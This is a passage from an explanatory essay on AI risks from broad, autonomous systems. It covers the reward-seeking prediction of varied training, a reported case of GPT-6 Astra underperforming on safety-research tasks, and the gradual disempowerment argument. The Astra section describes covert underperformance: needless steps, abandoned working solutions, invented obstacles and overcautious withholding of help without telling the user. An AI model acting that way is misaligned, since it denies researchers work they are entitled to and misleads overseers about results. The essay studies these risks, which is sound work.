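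The prediction depends on assumptions that may be wrong. *Physics of RL* assumes that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average, and that this skill transfers at least as well as the alternatives. It also assumes that getting better at the task itself doesn't help a system that reasons about the grader, which it calls unrealistic. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well and is not reward-seeking. Varied training should favour useful general skills as well as reward-seeking, and nobody yet knows how much it favours each. A reward-seeker might also behave well outside training, if it tries to do what a good grader would want.

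If the prediction is right, the varied tasks that developers use to make models general would also favour a motive the developers don't want. Training a narrow system, such as a loan-scoring model, on one table of repayments would not have this effect.

### Worse work on safety research

In August 2026, some OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing oddly poor work on AI safety projects. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, gave up on solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project made no progress for days until its researcher switched to another model.

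OpenAI published its investigation in November. The Chinese technology site ITHome describes the main experiment in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026). Researchers prepared pairs of coding tasks that differed only in the code's comments, documentation and names, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. They then scored the model's work against a checklist it could not see.

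Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety label and 16% under the capabilities label. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, completed almost the same share under both. The researchers then removed certain kinds of attempt to see what might explain the gap.

| Attempts removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also those with a written decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
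| Also those with any written ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The last row suggests that ethical doubts were related to the drop, even when the model never wrote down a decision to do less. The doubts may not have caused the drop, since a task that looks dangerous might produce both the doubts and the poor work. The gap grew by half when Astra was told to be careful, which fits excessive caution as an explanation.

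OpenAI also found the behaviour in its employees' everyday work. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its figures in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*: Astra's written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. The true rate may be higher, since most of the gap in the experiment came from attempts without any such written decision. The behaviour is one of the few risks in this group that people have both observed in use and reproduced in a controlled test.

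The gap was close to zero early in Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points. ITHome reports that one grader scored quiet underperformance more favourably than open refusal or full effort, but OpenAI couldn't establish that this was the cause. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research strategically.

Researchers disagree about how worrying this is. An OpenAI employee known as roon thinks the model is uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to misbehave, and sees little malice in it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks safety work resembles tasks that models learn to refuse, but not closely enough for them to refuse outright. Neel Nanda, another safety researcher, replied to roon that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sees the episode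 as a sign that developers don't understand their models well enough to let AI improve itself.

The innocent explanation seems most likely, but Nanda's point still holds. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another model, while one who gets poor work may wrongly conclude that a good idea has failed. This becomes more serious as AI leads more of the research at companies such as Anthropic.

A narrow tool could not do this. AlphaFold receives a chain of amino acids and cannot infer from it whether the user wants to cure a disease or cause one. A simple code-completion program might do slightly worse when the names in a file change, but only because the new names are unfamiliar. To treat the two labels differently for ethical reasons, a system needs broad enough knowledge to have a concept of safety research and associate it with something objectionable. It also needs enough autonomy to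 decide how much work to do over many steps, which makes missing effort hard to notice.

### Replacing people without a hostile goal

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future even if every AI system did what its owner asked. In their account, institutions serve people partly because of voting and the law, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on.

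If AI does this work better or more cheaply, institutions that keep relying on people will tend to lose to those that don't. This can happen even if nobody wants the overall result, because companies replace staff to match competitors and governments use AI to match rival states.

The effects could also reinforce one another. If companies made most of their profits without human workers, they would have more money to influence politics and less reason to care about public opinion. A government that got its revenue from those companies would depend less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which often have less need to respond to their citizens.

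Suppose wages make up 60 of every 100 units of national income. AI then makes the economy ten times as large, but wages fall to a tenth of the total. Workers are better off, because they now earn 100 units instead of 60. But their share of income has fallen from 60% to 10%, and they have lost much of their influence as customers and taxpayers. They might not object to this until their interests conflict with those of the people who receive the other 90%.

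This risk needs breadth because a narrow tool leaves people other work to do. It needs autonomy because a system that only advises leaves decisions to people, at least formally. Richard Ngo's worry about totalitarian rule through narrow tools is different because it involves a small group deliberately taking power.

Critics can reply that people will still own the machines and be able to vote. A country could tax AI companies and pay everyone a share, as some places do with oil revenue. This is a serious answer for democracies that act early, but it is less reassuring over the long run. Property and voting rights depend on institutions that enforce them, and those institutions would no longer need most people's work.

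Another reply is that AI systems could protect people's interests. If everyone had a loyal and capable assistant, it could warn them about a bad policy, explain the alternatives and help them organise. On this view, gradual disempowerment is hardly a separate problem from making AI loyal. But companies with loyal assistants would still compete. Each company's AI could correctly advise it to automate further, because it would lose customers if it stopped alone. People would need to agree on rules that bind everyone, and better advice might make agreement easier but wouldn't guarantee it.

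Some economists also expect that people would keep working even if AI were better at every job. If the supply of AI is limited, it is most productive to use AI where its advantage is largest and leave the other work to people. This argument shows that some work would remain, but not what it would pay or whether it would give people any bargaining power.

The case for gradual disempowerment so far rests on argument and historical comparisons. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems weekly by early 2026, but that in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than 10% of people used AI. People can also use AI heavily without being replaced by it. Better evidence would be a lasting fall in the share of income that goes to wages, together with governments getting less of their revenue from workers and becoming less responsive to them.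 Either could happen for other reasons, and by the time the pattern was clear, people might have less power to reverse it.
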